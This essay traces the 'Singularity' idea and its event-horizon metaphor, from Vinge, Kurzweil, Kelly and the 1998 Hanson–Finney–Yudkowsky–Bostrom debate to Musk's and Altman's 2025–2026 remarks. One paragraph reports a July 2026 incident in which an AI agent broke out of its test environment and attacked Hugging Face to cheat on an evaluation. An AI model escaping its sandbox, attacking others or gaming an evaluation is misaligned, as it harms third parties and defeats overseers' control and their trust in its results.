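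Brand used both the centre of the black hole and its boundary within a page. For the centre he quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wrote that there "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". He applied the boundary to society, writing that some people would ride new technology "over the event horizon into invisibility" while others lagged behind, still feeling its pull but unable to see it. He also compared the strain of rapid change to the way a black hole stretches a falling traveller like taffy. He worried that people who accepted the comparison were coming to treat the world a few decades ahead as unknowable rather than merely unknown, and that in this frame of mind recklessness could pass for decisiveness.

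### Kurzweil changes his mind about the horizon

Kurzweil preferred the event horizon, but he used it in two incompatible ways. In his exchange with More in February 2002, he argued that if the Singularity was a wall, change would have to become infinite at some date, and nobody could look past an infinity. Such a date would be "as impenetrable as the event horizon of a black hole", in which "the density of matter and energy is infinite". It is unclear whether he meant that the density was infinite at the horizon or somewhere inside the black hole. The argument fails either way, because it treats the barrier as a result of the infinity, while an event horizon hides what is behind it whether or not anything there is infinite.

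In 2002 Kurzweil was also using the event horizon to describe a view he was arguing against. He expected exponential growth, which never becomes infinite, and he thought this fitted More's surge better than the wall.

By 2005 Kurzweil had adopted the comparison. In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, he said that people find it hard to see beyond the event horizon of the coming Singularity, just as they do with a black hole. But physicists have drawn conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one, and he thought people could work out a good deal about the Singularity in the same way.

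Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, attacked the idea the following year in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. He described an object falling into a black hole past a point after which nobody can know anything about it, and called this disruption "on the way to infinity" a singularity. That point is the event horizon, and the singularity lies behind it. Kelly wrote that Vinge's Singularity had in the same way become "an impenetrable veil hiding our future from us", which also describes an event horizon.

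Kelly's main complaint was about graphs. One of Kurzweil's charts showed the major events in the history of life and technology coming faster and faster, along a straight line that stopped some decades before the present. The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, which implied that the Singularity was already happening. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that it was happening then. He called the Singularity "a traveling mirage" because exponential growth has the same shape at every point, so it always seems to shoot upwards at about the present.

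Kelly also doubted that humans were clever enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind better than its own, and people might be in the same position. Kelly thought that even if the change did come, nobody living through it would notice. Kelly imagined a caveman who suddenly realises that he and his friends are talking, and whose friends ask what he means by "talking".

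In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension invalid because the chart's time axis was logarithmic. On such an axis, each equal step covers a shorter stretch of time than the last, and the present lies infinitely far along it, so no line can reach it. He agreed that exponential growth was smooth and looked the same everywhere, but argued that its effect on the world changed. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three more doublings ten years later, from 10 million to 80 million, had a far greater effect, though the curve looked identical. To Kelly's chimpanzee he replied that chimpanzees lack the thumbs and the brains to make technology, while people were already simulating parts of the human brain.

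He then corrected the metaphor, writing that it referred to the event horizon and had nothing to do with a point of infinity. Densities at the horizon "are not infinite", he wrote, but merely large enough to make it difficult to see past. He was right to drop the infinity, but the shape of spacetime, not density, keeps the light in. As the water example shows, a large black hole can form at ordinary densities, and there may be no matter at all at the horizon itself.

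Kurzweil said "difficult" rather than "impossible" because of Hawking radiation, a faint glow that quantum theory predicts black holes should give off. If this radiation is linked to what happened inside, someone might in principle recover that information from it, a view Hawking had recently come to accept. This only weakly supports Kurzweil's optimism about forecasting, because nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a real black hole, and its counterpart in human history would have to be a message from after the Singularity. His 2005 argument, that people can reason about what they cannot see, is better. Physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have a well-tested theory that still holds across the horizon. Kurzweil believed his curves of exponential growth gave him such a theory for technology. If the curves stop holding once superintelligence arrives, the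 better comparison is with the gravitational singularity, where the physicists' theory fails, than with the horizon.

Kurzweil ended by agreeing with Kelly that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". An event horizon, however, is a sharp boundary, since light can escape only from outside it. Their view fits the physics only from the perspective of someone falling into the black hole, who crosses the horizon without noticing. Kelly's caveman story describes that experience better than anything in Kurzweil's reply.

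### Does the Singularity behave like an event horizon?

A black hole fits More's fixed wall but not his moving one. Its horizon grows when matter falls in, but it doesn't retreat from a traveller, who reaches it and goes through. A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, proposes calling Kurzweil's Singularity an event horizon because, to someone falling in, the horizon "always appears to be further down". That is a fair description of how it looks, since a traveller who has crossed the horizon still sees a dark patch ahead, but she can no longer leave. Fog or the horizon at sea would better suit the view that foresight will keep pace with progress.

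An event horizon hides what is inside it and stops it from leaving, and people have used the comparison for both purposes. In physics these are the same fact, because neither light nor travellers can get out, but it affects different people. An observer outside can't see in but is still free to leave. Someone inside can't leave, but she can still see out, because light from the stars continues to fall in after her, and she knows that she will end at the centre. So "we can't see what is coming" and "we can't turn back" are independent claims, and either may be true of a process without the other.

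The comparison with an event horizon also does not explain why life after the Singularity would be harder to foresee than life before it. A horizon stops light from reaching an observer, but no light from any part of the future reaches people now, and they still use models to predict some of it, such as when the Sun will rise next Tuesday. If life after the Singularity is harder to foresee, the reason must be that the models stop working, which is what Vinge meant by "singularity".

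Physicists argue about how far a horizon depends on the observer. Some horizons clearly do depend on the observer. If a rocket accelerated forever at one Earth gravity, light from more than about a light year behind would never catch up with it, so the crew would have an event horizon behind them. If they cut the engine, the light would eventually reach them and the horizon would be gone. Under Aaronson's post, the mathematician Greg Kuperberg maintained that every event horizon is relative in this way, "a type of mirage", because one first has to choose an observer to whom a traveller who crosses it can never return. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan thought a black hole's horizon deserved a special status, since everyone who hovers at a fixed distance from the hole shares it. They agreed that there is no physical membrane at the horizon.

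Kurzweil's version of the Singularity also depends on the observer. He told More that every change would be comprehensible to someone at the time, even if that someone was a superintelligence. In the debate about the Singularity, whether someone can follow events depends entirely on how intelligent they are. But intelligence makes no difference to what an observer can see of a black hole, which depends on where she is and how she moves.

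The comparison is weakest in how the hidden thing affects everyone else. Whatever happens behind an event horizon can't affect anyone outside, so the horizon makes the rest of the universe easier to predict. Physicists worry much more about "naked" singularities, which would have no horizon around them. Anything might come out of one, and earlier events would not determine what. The philosopher John Earman imagined lost socks and televisions showing an old Nixon speech. In 1969 the physicist Roger Penrose conjectured that singularities are always hidden behind horizons, but counterexamples have ruled out several versions of the idea, and physicists still disagree about how to state it. Vinge expected a superintelligence to change everyone's life in ways they could see but could not have foreseen, so a naked singularity would have suited his idea better than either the horizon or the singularity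 of an ordinary black hole.

### "Past the event horizon" in 2025 and 2026

The phrase has since spread from mailing lists to the heads of AI companies. Early in 2025 Elon Musk posted that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* explained that by "singularity" he meant the point when AI surpasses human intelligence. Musk seems to have meant only that this point was close, not that people couldn't see past it or turn back.

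In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He can't have meant the event horizon as a limit on what we can foresee, because he went straight on to forecast what lay beyond it. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027. He admitted that it was hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but near the end he wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit, and the dark areas are receding fast".

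When Altman wrote "The takeoff has started", he seems to have meant a process that was already under way and would now keep itself going. He described several loops that could do this: AI helps researchers build better AI, profits pay for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots. These loops don't show that people can no longer turn back. Much of the essay assumes that people can still direct the process, whereas the woman inside the black hole cannot choose where she is going. Altman wanted the industry to solve the problem of making AI do what people want, and wanted society to decide the limits within which people could use it.

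Fortune (2025) used "event horizon" in yet another sense, to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman had been more careful, calling the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement and saying it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided.

Altman also wrote that "from a relativistic perspective" the Singularity happens bit by bit. If he was thinking of a black hole, he had mixed up the observers. The fall seems to slow down to a distant observer, while the person falling crosses the horizon in a short time by her own watch. His next remark, that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", resembles the argument Kelly used in 2006 to show that the Singularity was a mirage. Altman used it instead to reassure people who, in his view, were already inside a Singularity.

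A year later, Musk and Altman no longer spoke of an event horizon. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk responded to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity", and that Altman said much the same on a podcast. Taken literally, this would put them at the centre of the black hole, where the traveller's path ends. The article contrasts Altman's gradual change with Kurzweil's "unmistakable break", after which progress becomes impossible to predict. This is unfair to Kurzweil, who had denied in 2006 that the Singularity was a single event and had always insisted that people could say meaningful things about what followed.

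Some journalists now include both meanings in the definition. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, from August 2026, describes a point beyond which people can no longer "predict or control" the evolution of technology. But most of the argument that summer was about control. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify as the Singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down.

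Bostrom gave the most accurate version of the comparison. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that it may be impossible to know exactly when people enter the Singularity. He compared this to someone falling into a black hole, who will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, though everything still seems the same to them. He meant that people may lose the ability to turn back without noticing. This also counts against Altman's sentence of 2025, because if the Singularity resembles an event horizon, nobody can tell from their own position that they have passed it.

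In October 2026, Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* began with the breakdown of spacetime at a gravitational singularity. It acknowledged that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy, then asked whether people were reaching "that point of no return". Its evidence, which all bears on whether people can turn back, was that AI models had become very capable and hard to control and might soon improve themselves without supervision.

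The scientist Gary Marcus, also quoted in The Week, answered such claims by saying that people could still switch the systems off if they wanted to, and that greed was the main reason they didn't. If he is right, nobody has yet crossed an event horizon in Bostrom's sense. His argument doesn't affect Vinge's claim, because people may be able to switch off a machine and still have no idea what it will do if they leave it running.

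## Vinge's case that the future beyond superintelligence cannot be known

Vinge took the name for his idea from black holes, but his argument for it rested on his view of minds. He stated his conclusion most strongly in a 1995 conversation with Kevin Kelly in *Wired*, extracted in Elon University's collection of predictions. He said that machines as smart as humans would soon lead to machines smarter than any human, and he called this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

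### The argument step by step

Vinge never set out his argument as a proof, but his essays and Yudkowsky's early posts supply all the steps:

1. Once superintelligence exists, minds greater than human ones will decide what happens.
2. To foresee what a mind will do, a forecaster has to reproduce its thinking.
3. A lesser mind cannot reproduce the thinking of a greater one.
4. So people cannot foresee what will happen once superintelligence exists, and it is no use extending trends past that point.

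The first step is to argue that people will no longer be in charge, because if they were, they could foresee much of the future from their own plans. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, another version of his essay, complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that people could no more use such a machine as their tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one.

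Almost by definition, a lesser mind cannot reproduce a greater one's thinking. If a person could think every thought of a superintelligence just as fast, the superintelligence would not be much more intelligent than that person.

Vinge's case depends mostly on the claim that foresight requires reproducing the thinking, which is the claim he defended least. People constantly predict things whose workings they can't follow. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can track them, but anyone can predict that the pressure will rise if the air is heated in a sealed bottle. Vinge's case holds only if superintelligences are different, and what they do overall depends on details of their thinking that people cannot reach. His critics mostly attacked this point.

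Dan Clemmensen, another list member, gave the best defence of this step in July 1998. Hanson had offered his own paper as proof that one could predict life after the Singularity from first principles. Clemmensen praised its reasoning but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want. A forecaster who doesn't reproduce a superintelligence's thinking has to assume its goals, and it is hard to see what could justify that assumption except knowledge of its mind.

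Hanson restated his opponents' position fairly in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message from the same month. He took them to mean that any analysis of future minds would miss the important concepts, because minds like ours cannot grasp them. If so, forecasters wouldn't notice that their forecasts had left anything out.

### The argument from speed

Vinge also had an argument that works even if people could understand everything a superintelligence did. He expected that computers would simulate the results of an idea far faster than people can imagine them. In a passage that Hanson quoted to the list, Vinge wrote that the speed-up would then have "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase". Finney added that the simulations might also be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person could picture.

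Vinge imagined prisoners outwitting jailers who thought a million times more slowly. A mind that much faster than a human's would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, the mind would have the equivalent of two million years to prepare. Even if people could follow each step with enough explanation, their plans would be based on conditions that had already changed.

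Vinge thought the start of the Singularity might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, later.

Hanson accepted part of this. He thought most thoughtful people would admit that they could hardly picture what their descendants might become after a billion years of technological progress. Vinge's radical claim, as Hanson saw it, was that such a change would take only a few years. The argument from speed therefore depends on whether the change would come that soon. Hanson doubted that it would, because growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and had sped up little in the past century although computers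 became vastly faster. Finney replied that computers might have to reach some threshold before they made much difference.

Speed is also a better reason to doubt that people's plans will work than to doubt their forecasts. Someone in the path of an avalanche may know exactly what is coming and still have no time to act.

### The opaque wall

In the 1993 essay, Vinge took his first evidence from his own field, science fiction. He wrote that "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their strangest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires, and not just galactic ones, now seemed a matter for posthumans. Vinge expected other creative people to notice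 the same thing, and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

Vinge encountered the problem of depicting superintelligence early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which he told Strange Horizons appeared in *Analog* in 1966, is about a chimpanzee made intelligent by a link to a computer. In *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge recalled that he never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment. He once tried something similar, and *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

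Campbell was probably right about the story, but a novelist has a harder job than a forecaster, because writing a convincing superhuman character means doing some of its thinking. A novelist with no gift for music cannot write a great composer's next symphony but can safely predict that there will be one. The difficulty writers have in portraying a superintelligence is good evidence that people cannot think its thoughts, but this is only weak evidence that they can predict nothing about it.

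Vinge found a way around this limit in his fiction. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature allow superhuman minds only towards the edge of the galaxy, so they and ordinary people can appear in the same plot. He told the 1998 debaters that he had invented these zones partly to have somewhere to play with the different possibilities.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge's favorite comparison was with animals. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes a version from 1997. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to that year, Vinge said, people could explain to him within a day or two how everything worked, and he would probably love it. A goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". People can come to understand the results of ordinary technical progress, as Twain could, but Vinge thought the world after the Singularity would be as incomprehensible to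 them as 1997 would be to the goldfish.

Twain could not have predicted 1997, but he could have understood it once he got there and someone explained it. Vinge meant that people would not understand the new world even after it had arrived and someone patiently explained it to them, which is a stronger claim than that their forecasts would fail.

The goldfish comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't establish it. Nobody can explain anything to a goldfish because it has no language, whereas people have language, mathematics and the ability to write down what they can't hold in their heads. These may be enough for people to follow a greater mind slowly and in outline, as Hanson believed, but they may not be. Nature offers no precedent, because the many animals that face minds far greater than their own don't have language.

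Near the end of the debate, Vinge explained why he would not replace "singularity" with "horizon". He agreed that "horizon" was the better word for anyone who became greater than human along the way. For everyone else, he expected a change about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish. He thought "horizon" sounded too much like past technological changes, which the human mind had been flexible enough to absorb.

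### Minds that merge and divide

His other objection to "horizon" was that it suggests a traveller who stays the same person throughout. A child contains everything the early embryo was, but it seems odd to say that the embryo has simply been enhanced. Vinge thought becoming superhuman might be this kind of change. He had raised a similar problem about living forever in 1993. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop more than a person, while one that did grow would eventually have little fellow feeling for the mind it started as.

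Vinge also expected greater minds to have no fixed boundaries. They could copy parts of themselves, merge with others, and grow or shrink to suit the problem they were working on. He described two models for this in a short 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies in the debate. Bacteria exchange genes so freely that the losers in a competition often contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and split up, and a failed company's knowledge can survive in others. Vinge imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, in which very large minds would form to work on a hard problem and then break down into smaller ones, some perhaps of human size.

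This matters for prediction because people usually predict one another by asking what they would do in the other person's place. That method assumes a single person with lasting interests, as does much of law, economics and ethics. For example, keeping a promise requires that the person who made it still exists, and a fair election requires that voters can't copy themselves. Vinge concluded in the 1993 essay that the new era would not fit the traditional frame of good and evil, which he thought depended on minds being isolated and unchanging.

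This is Vinge's most useful evidence because it identifies a specific assumption that might fail and explains how. But it depends on how superhuman minds are built. Vinge admitted that several of his points rested on guesses about this, especially on comparisons with computer networks, and added "Sorry!" The essay also describes in some detail a world that it calls "beyond human knowing". Vinge recognized the irony, and introduced the essay to the debaters as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a "sic" and a smiley.

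### Yudkowsky's stronger version

Yudkowsky went further than Vinge. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he used *Sites* (1996) to announce an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote that its purpose was to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay explained why discussing life after the Singularity was futile, and offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. It was still in circulation when the list argued over definitions in July 2001, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) is dated two months earlier.

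In October 1997 Ramez Naam, who later became a science-fiction writer, objected to the comparison with an event horizon. He preferred "event fog", in which people see less clearly the further they look. He also thought physics could at least set limits on what superintelligences could do, such as how much computing could fit into a given volume or how quickly they could spread across the galaxy.

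Yudkowsky (1997), in *Constraints on the "singularity"*, rejected both ideas. He wrote that after a few rounds of improving itself, a superintelligence would be "twenty trillion lightyears into the cloud", so it hardly mattered how gradually the cloud thickened. He said people already had trouble predicting other human cultures, and he thought predicting a transhuman mind was as mathematically impossible as "an abacus simulating a PowerPC 604", a computer chip of the time.

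He then challenged anyone to propose a physical limit that he could not get round. He answered the limit on computing in a given volume by saying that one could balance ordinary matter with negative matter, keeping the total mass at zero so that nothing collapsed into a black hole. He claimed that the computing power of the universe was infinite. He also said that general relativity made the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary", so superintelligences could fill the universe in no time at all.

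These are poor answers. Nobody has found any negative matter, and in relativity the speed of light is the one speed all observers agree on. Yudkowsky made a better point in his last line, where he caught himself writing about a theoretical maximum and asked "Whose theory?" Every such limit comes from human physics, which a greater mind might correct. But the same doubt applies to any forecast, including his own prediction that the superintelligence would keep improving itself.

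The abacus example doesn't support the case for unknowability either. An abacus with enough beads, and a user patient enough to follow the rules, can carry out any calculation that a PowerPC can, though it would take far longer. Damien Sullivan, another commentator in the 1998 debate, made a similar point about people. He argued that a human with a very sharp pencil and a very large piece of paper can work through any computer program step by step, so no program is beyond human understanding.

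Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this "flat wrong". He imagined a process that no computing machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could reproduce. The brain, which he estimated has about 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between its cells), could follow small parts of the process but never hold the whole. A person simulating it on paper would understand it no better than a dog trained to push the symbols around. This is a good answer about understanding, but it does not by itself rule out prediction, because anyone who finished the simulation would know what the process did, even without understanding why. They would get the answer far too late, so the argument depends partly on speed.

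He called this the complexity barrier, and added a "simplicity barrier". He argued that most of what people take for granted about life comes from evolution, the everyday behaviour of matter, or competition between separate agents. A superintelligence might have no use for any of the three. He therefore proposed that anyone making predictions about life after the Singularity must be able to justify them to an AI that starts with no assumptions. For instance, someone who predicts that superintelligences will trade with one another would first have to explain why there would be several of them and why any of them would lack something.

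The paper ends with the words "The Singularity is beyond our comprehension", but by then Yudkowsky had limited the claim to what goes on inside superintelligent minds and allowed that people might still understand their goals. He thought he might even bet that their visible behaviour would follow a few simple rules. As far as he could tell, humanity's fate depended on three questions: whether superintelligences would still need atoms for anything, whether they would value humans, and if so, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He had no idea what the answers were, but listing the possible outcomes and their conditions was a kind of forecast. Two years earlier he had dismissed the whole subject as futile.

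### What Vinge conceded in 1998

Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that this was possible, but objected to Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In his replies, Vinge reduced this to a milder claim that he still thought very credible, that superhuman intelligence would produce kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

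This is a large retreat from "completely unknowable". The new wording only compares future progress with past progress, and it leaves open that people could understand some of what comes. It doesn't specify how much less they would understand. Vinge's story about Mark Twain comes closest to a test, since someone could at least check whether a few days of patient explanation were enough.

Hanson had argued that a creature with a human level of understanding could also grasp higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view", close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

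He credited two big influences with the change. One was probably the 1997 interview. Vinge mentioned that More's doubts about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence had come up there, and that he had dealt with them in his answer to Hanson. The other was probably the idea of intelligence spread over many cooperating parts. In his message to the list on 16 September, Vinge said he had been impressed since 1993 by the development of computer systems made of many small processes and by "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for a superorganism made up of people and their machines. Vinge expected Metaman to arrive gently, and recalled someone in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought it had happened centuries ago.

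Vinge pointed out that the self-aware part of a person is probably a small fraction of what goes on in the brain. The self-aware part of a superhuman intelligence might likewise be no greater than a human intellect, with vast amounts of work going on beneath it. Such a creature would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good "intuition", though as a whole it would be far more creative and competent. Vinge took this idea from Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as made up of many simpler agents.

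If superintelligences were like this, people might be able to talk to the top agent and understand what it wanted, even though they could not work out how it would get it. That would give them some foresight without reproducing its thinking, which is impossible according to the strong argument. Clemmensen's objection would still partly apply, because the agent's wishes might come from parts of the superintelligence that nobody could follow, just as people's wishes often come from parts of their minds that they cannot follow.

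Hanson was mostly satisfied. On 7 September he told the list that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though "for some reason" he still liked to use the word. Vinge told Strange Horizons that his opinions about the Singularity had not changed substantially since 1981, except on how likely the various routes to it were. In a 2012 interview with Wired, he explained that he had thought of a black hole because "only a few types of information" can get out of one. Because this explanation allows some information to escape, it fits his 1998 claim better than the one he made in Wired in 1995.

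## The reply that the future is foggy but not closed

Several transhumanists expected superintelligence as firmly as Vinge did but thought he had exaggerated how much it would obscure the future. Hanson expressed this view in his comment for the 1998 debate, writing that he saw no sharp horizon because people's vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". If he was right, better analysis could help people foresee a little more, which it could not do if a horizon hid the future completely.

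### Why goldfish don't understand people

Vinge's comparison with a goldfish assumes that intelligence is a scale, and that no creature can understand another much higher on it. Hanson thought the goldfish fails simply because it can't handle abstract ideas, whereas people can state almost any claim, including claims about things no one has ever seen. He thought that acquiring general language was arguably the most important recent step in evolution. If he was right, we can't use the gap between goldfish and people to judge the gap between people and superintelligences, because a line of creatures goes from having no abstract thought to having it only once.

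Like Sullivan, he relied on the fact that a slow general-purpose computer can eventually compute anything a faster one can. On the list in July 1998, Eugene Leitl objected that insects perceive and represent infinitely more than viroids, which are infectious scraps of genetic material simpler than any virus. He thought it presumptuous to suppose that nothing could be as far above people as insects are above viroids. Sullivan answered that this was no more presumptuous than supposing that nobody would invent a computer language fundamentally more powerful than existing ones. He took his example from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who described a language called Floop that can express every possible computation, and a still more powerful one, Gloop, that doesn't exist.

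The result about computers assumes unlimited time and memory, and people have neither. In his July message, Hanson admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation, and that people are slow and forgetful. But he thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important. Groups in 1998 already understood things that no single member did. For example, Sullivan had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747.

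Hanson's argument requires that a superintelligence's thinking can be divided into parts, as an airliner can. Engineers can build an airliner because one person can understand each part and how it joins the next. A large enough team could follow thinking that divided up in the same way, given time. But if everything in it depends on everything else, as in the process Yudkowsky imagined for his complexity barrier, a million people could each check a fragment without any of them understanding the whole. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had evidence about which kind of mind anyone would build.

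Hanson also argued from Vinge's own work. Vinge had used the existing sciences of mind to work out how strange future minds might be, and to invent aliens like the Tines of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, packs of dog-like animals, each pack forming one person. Hanson thought such concepts could describe a wide variety of possible minds. People could then ask which of these minds someone would want to build, and which would compete well against the others. This is a reasonable research programme, but the Tines are roughly as intelligent as humans, so inventing them doesn't show that anyone can work out what a superintelligence would be like.

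Hanson's opponents expected the world to start producing creatures nobody could imagine before it had produced many of those in his zoo, and they expected the unimaginable ones to be the ones that mattered. He replied that this would mean a terrible failing in artificial intelligence research, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. That could still be true, since in 1998 none of those fields could build or fully explain even one mind of human ability.

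Hanson was more persuasive about how knowledge of the future grows. Leitl had said he wasn't even sure Darwin's theory would still hold among superintelligences, and Clemmensen had asked for predictions from first principles. Hanson replied that people can express only a tiny fraction of what they know as equations. The best experts in banking, he wrote, already know things that bear on banking after the Singularity. He also argued that people in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had, and that people would probably know more still in ten years. Since such knowledge accumulates gradually, he saw no sharp boundary beyond which people knew nothing.

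Another list member pointed out that confidence in human insight had also produced Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology. Hanson's bankers can help only if banking still exists, and a forecaster who assumes it will is already answering the kind of question that Clemmensen thought nobody could answer.

### What insects know about people

Hal Finney accepted a comparison even more humbling than Vinge's and drew a hopeful conclusion from it. In a July 1998 post, which he repeated for the debate in September, he considered the common remark that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. The remark implies that people would understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about people. But insects probably don't understand anything in the human sense, so Finney asked what they do instead.

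A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Even if it does all this as mechanically as an industrial robot, its instincts amount to a model of a world that includes people. Finney thought this model predicted human behaviour fairly well in its own terms. To a butterfly, a person is a large animal and a possible threat. Some people do try to catch butterflies, so a butterfly that flies away has made a successful prediction. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years without knowing anything about law or music. Humans might likewise predict the few things about posthumans that they could express in human terms.

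Finney showed that a mind can predict part of what a far greater mind does without reproducing its thinking, which Vinge's strong argument had ruled out. It is less clear how much comfort people should take from this, because insects evolved their instincts over millions of years, as those with the wrong instincts died, whereas people would be meeting superintelligence for the first time. Insects' instincts also fail when people do something new, so a cockroach that runs from a descending shoe will still eat poisoned bait.

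Hanson praised Finney's analysis but found something else disturbing in the comparison. People mostly kill ants when they can, because they have no way to ask ants for anything. Hanson wrote that if someone could offer ants a cup of syrup to clear the dust from a chalked area, people would love ants and the ants' future would be secure. He thought pieces of software had better prospects than ants, though they were usually much stupider, because programmers could tell them what to do and combine them. People can take instructions about almost anything, so he thought that if posthumans had no use for people, it would be because people couldn't do the work or because something else did it more cheaply.

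Gerhard Kessell-Haak thought chimpanzees were a better comparison than insects because they have complex social lives and some sense of self. He wrote that caged chimpanzees can predict to some extent what their keepers will do inside the cage, but can't come close to understanding the deeper concepts that drive them. A chimpanzee may know when breakfast comes without knowing that the zoo is short of money and about to close. It can forecast everyday events but not the decisions that determine what happens to it. Finney's argument allows for people to be in this position too.

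James Ganong compared people before the Singularity to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that they could say nothing meaningful about what came after it. Hanson drew the opposite conclusion, replying that working out the adult world is a child's full-time job and that nearly all children succeed at it. But children succeed partly because their brains grow into adult brains while they study. The example is therefore encouraging for anyone who expects to grow along with the superintelligences, but it has little bearing on people who stay as they are.

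### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom thought people could predict much more than an insect can. For example, he expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected there might be only one.

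He then suggested that people might predict a good deal more by asking what a superintelligence would want. His reasoning went as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or will become them, so they can influence what those minds value.
2. A superintelligence will not abandon its most basic values just because it is intelligent. Bostrom thought that the urge to rebel and find some worthier goal was at most a fact about human psychology.
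3. Its technology will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values.
4. The world will therefore settle into whatever state best satisfies them.

Bostrom called each such final state an attractor, each course leading to one a track, and the idea itself the "track hypothesis". On this view, forecasters can list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, and work out where each would lead, without having to follow the superintelligence's thoughts. If the builders wanted as much pleasure as possible, for instance, colonised matter would gradually become whatever structures produce the most pleasure. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could plausibly want only to turn the universe into park benches, but he couldn't imagine why anyone would build one like that.

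The hypothesis answers Clemmensen's claim that nobody could justify an assumption about a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom's justification is that someone will have chosen them. This holds only if the builders give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could leave it with others. The future would then still follow a track, but one missing from the forecaster's list, and the park benches would be easier to explain. The hypothesis also does not cover a future with many superintelligences that have different values, none of them strong enough to impose its own.

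The prediction about space doesn't depend much on the list. A mind that wants pleasure and a mind that wants park benches could both use more matter, so both have a reason to expand. A mind that could satisfy its goals at home would have no such reason. Yudkowsky reported that there were excellent arguments on both sides about whether superintelligences would still need atoms, and that these arguments changed every month.

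Astronomers could in principle check Bostrom's forecast against other civilisations. At half the speed of light, a wave of colonisation would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, a very short time compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion years. Nobody has seen such a wave. Vinge had suggested that civilisations past their Singularity might be too weird for anyone to interact with, but Bostrom thought they should be conspicuous. If he is right about expansion, the absence of such a wave means that civilisations rarely or never get that far. Vinge partly agreed in his replies to the commentators, writing that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better than the Singularity.

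Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that something is predictable if a forecaster has grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence beforehand made it very probable. By this standard, the future after superintelligence is unpredictable only if people have no reason to prefer one forecast to another. Mitchell Porter joked about that position in the last of the selected posts by Finney and colleagues. He announced that he had discovered what would happen at the Singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, which had come down against Bostrom's expanding sphere.

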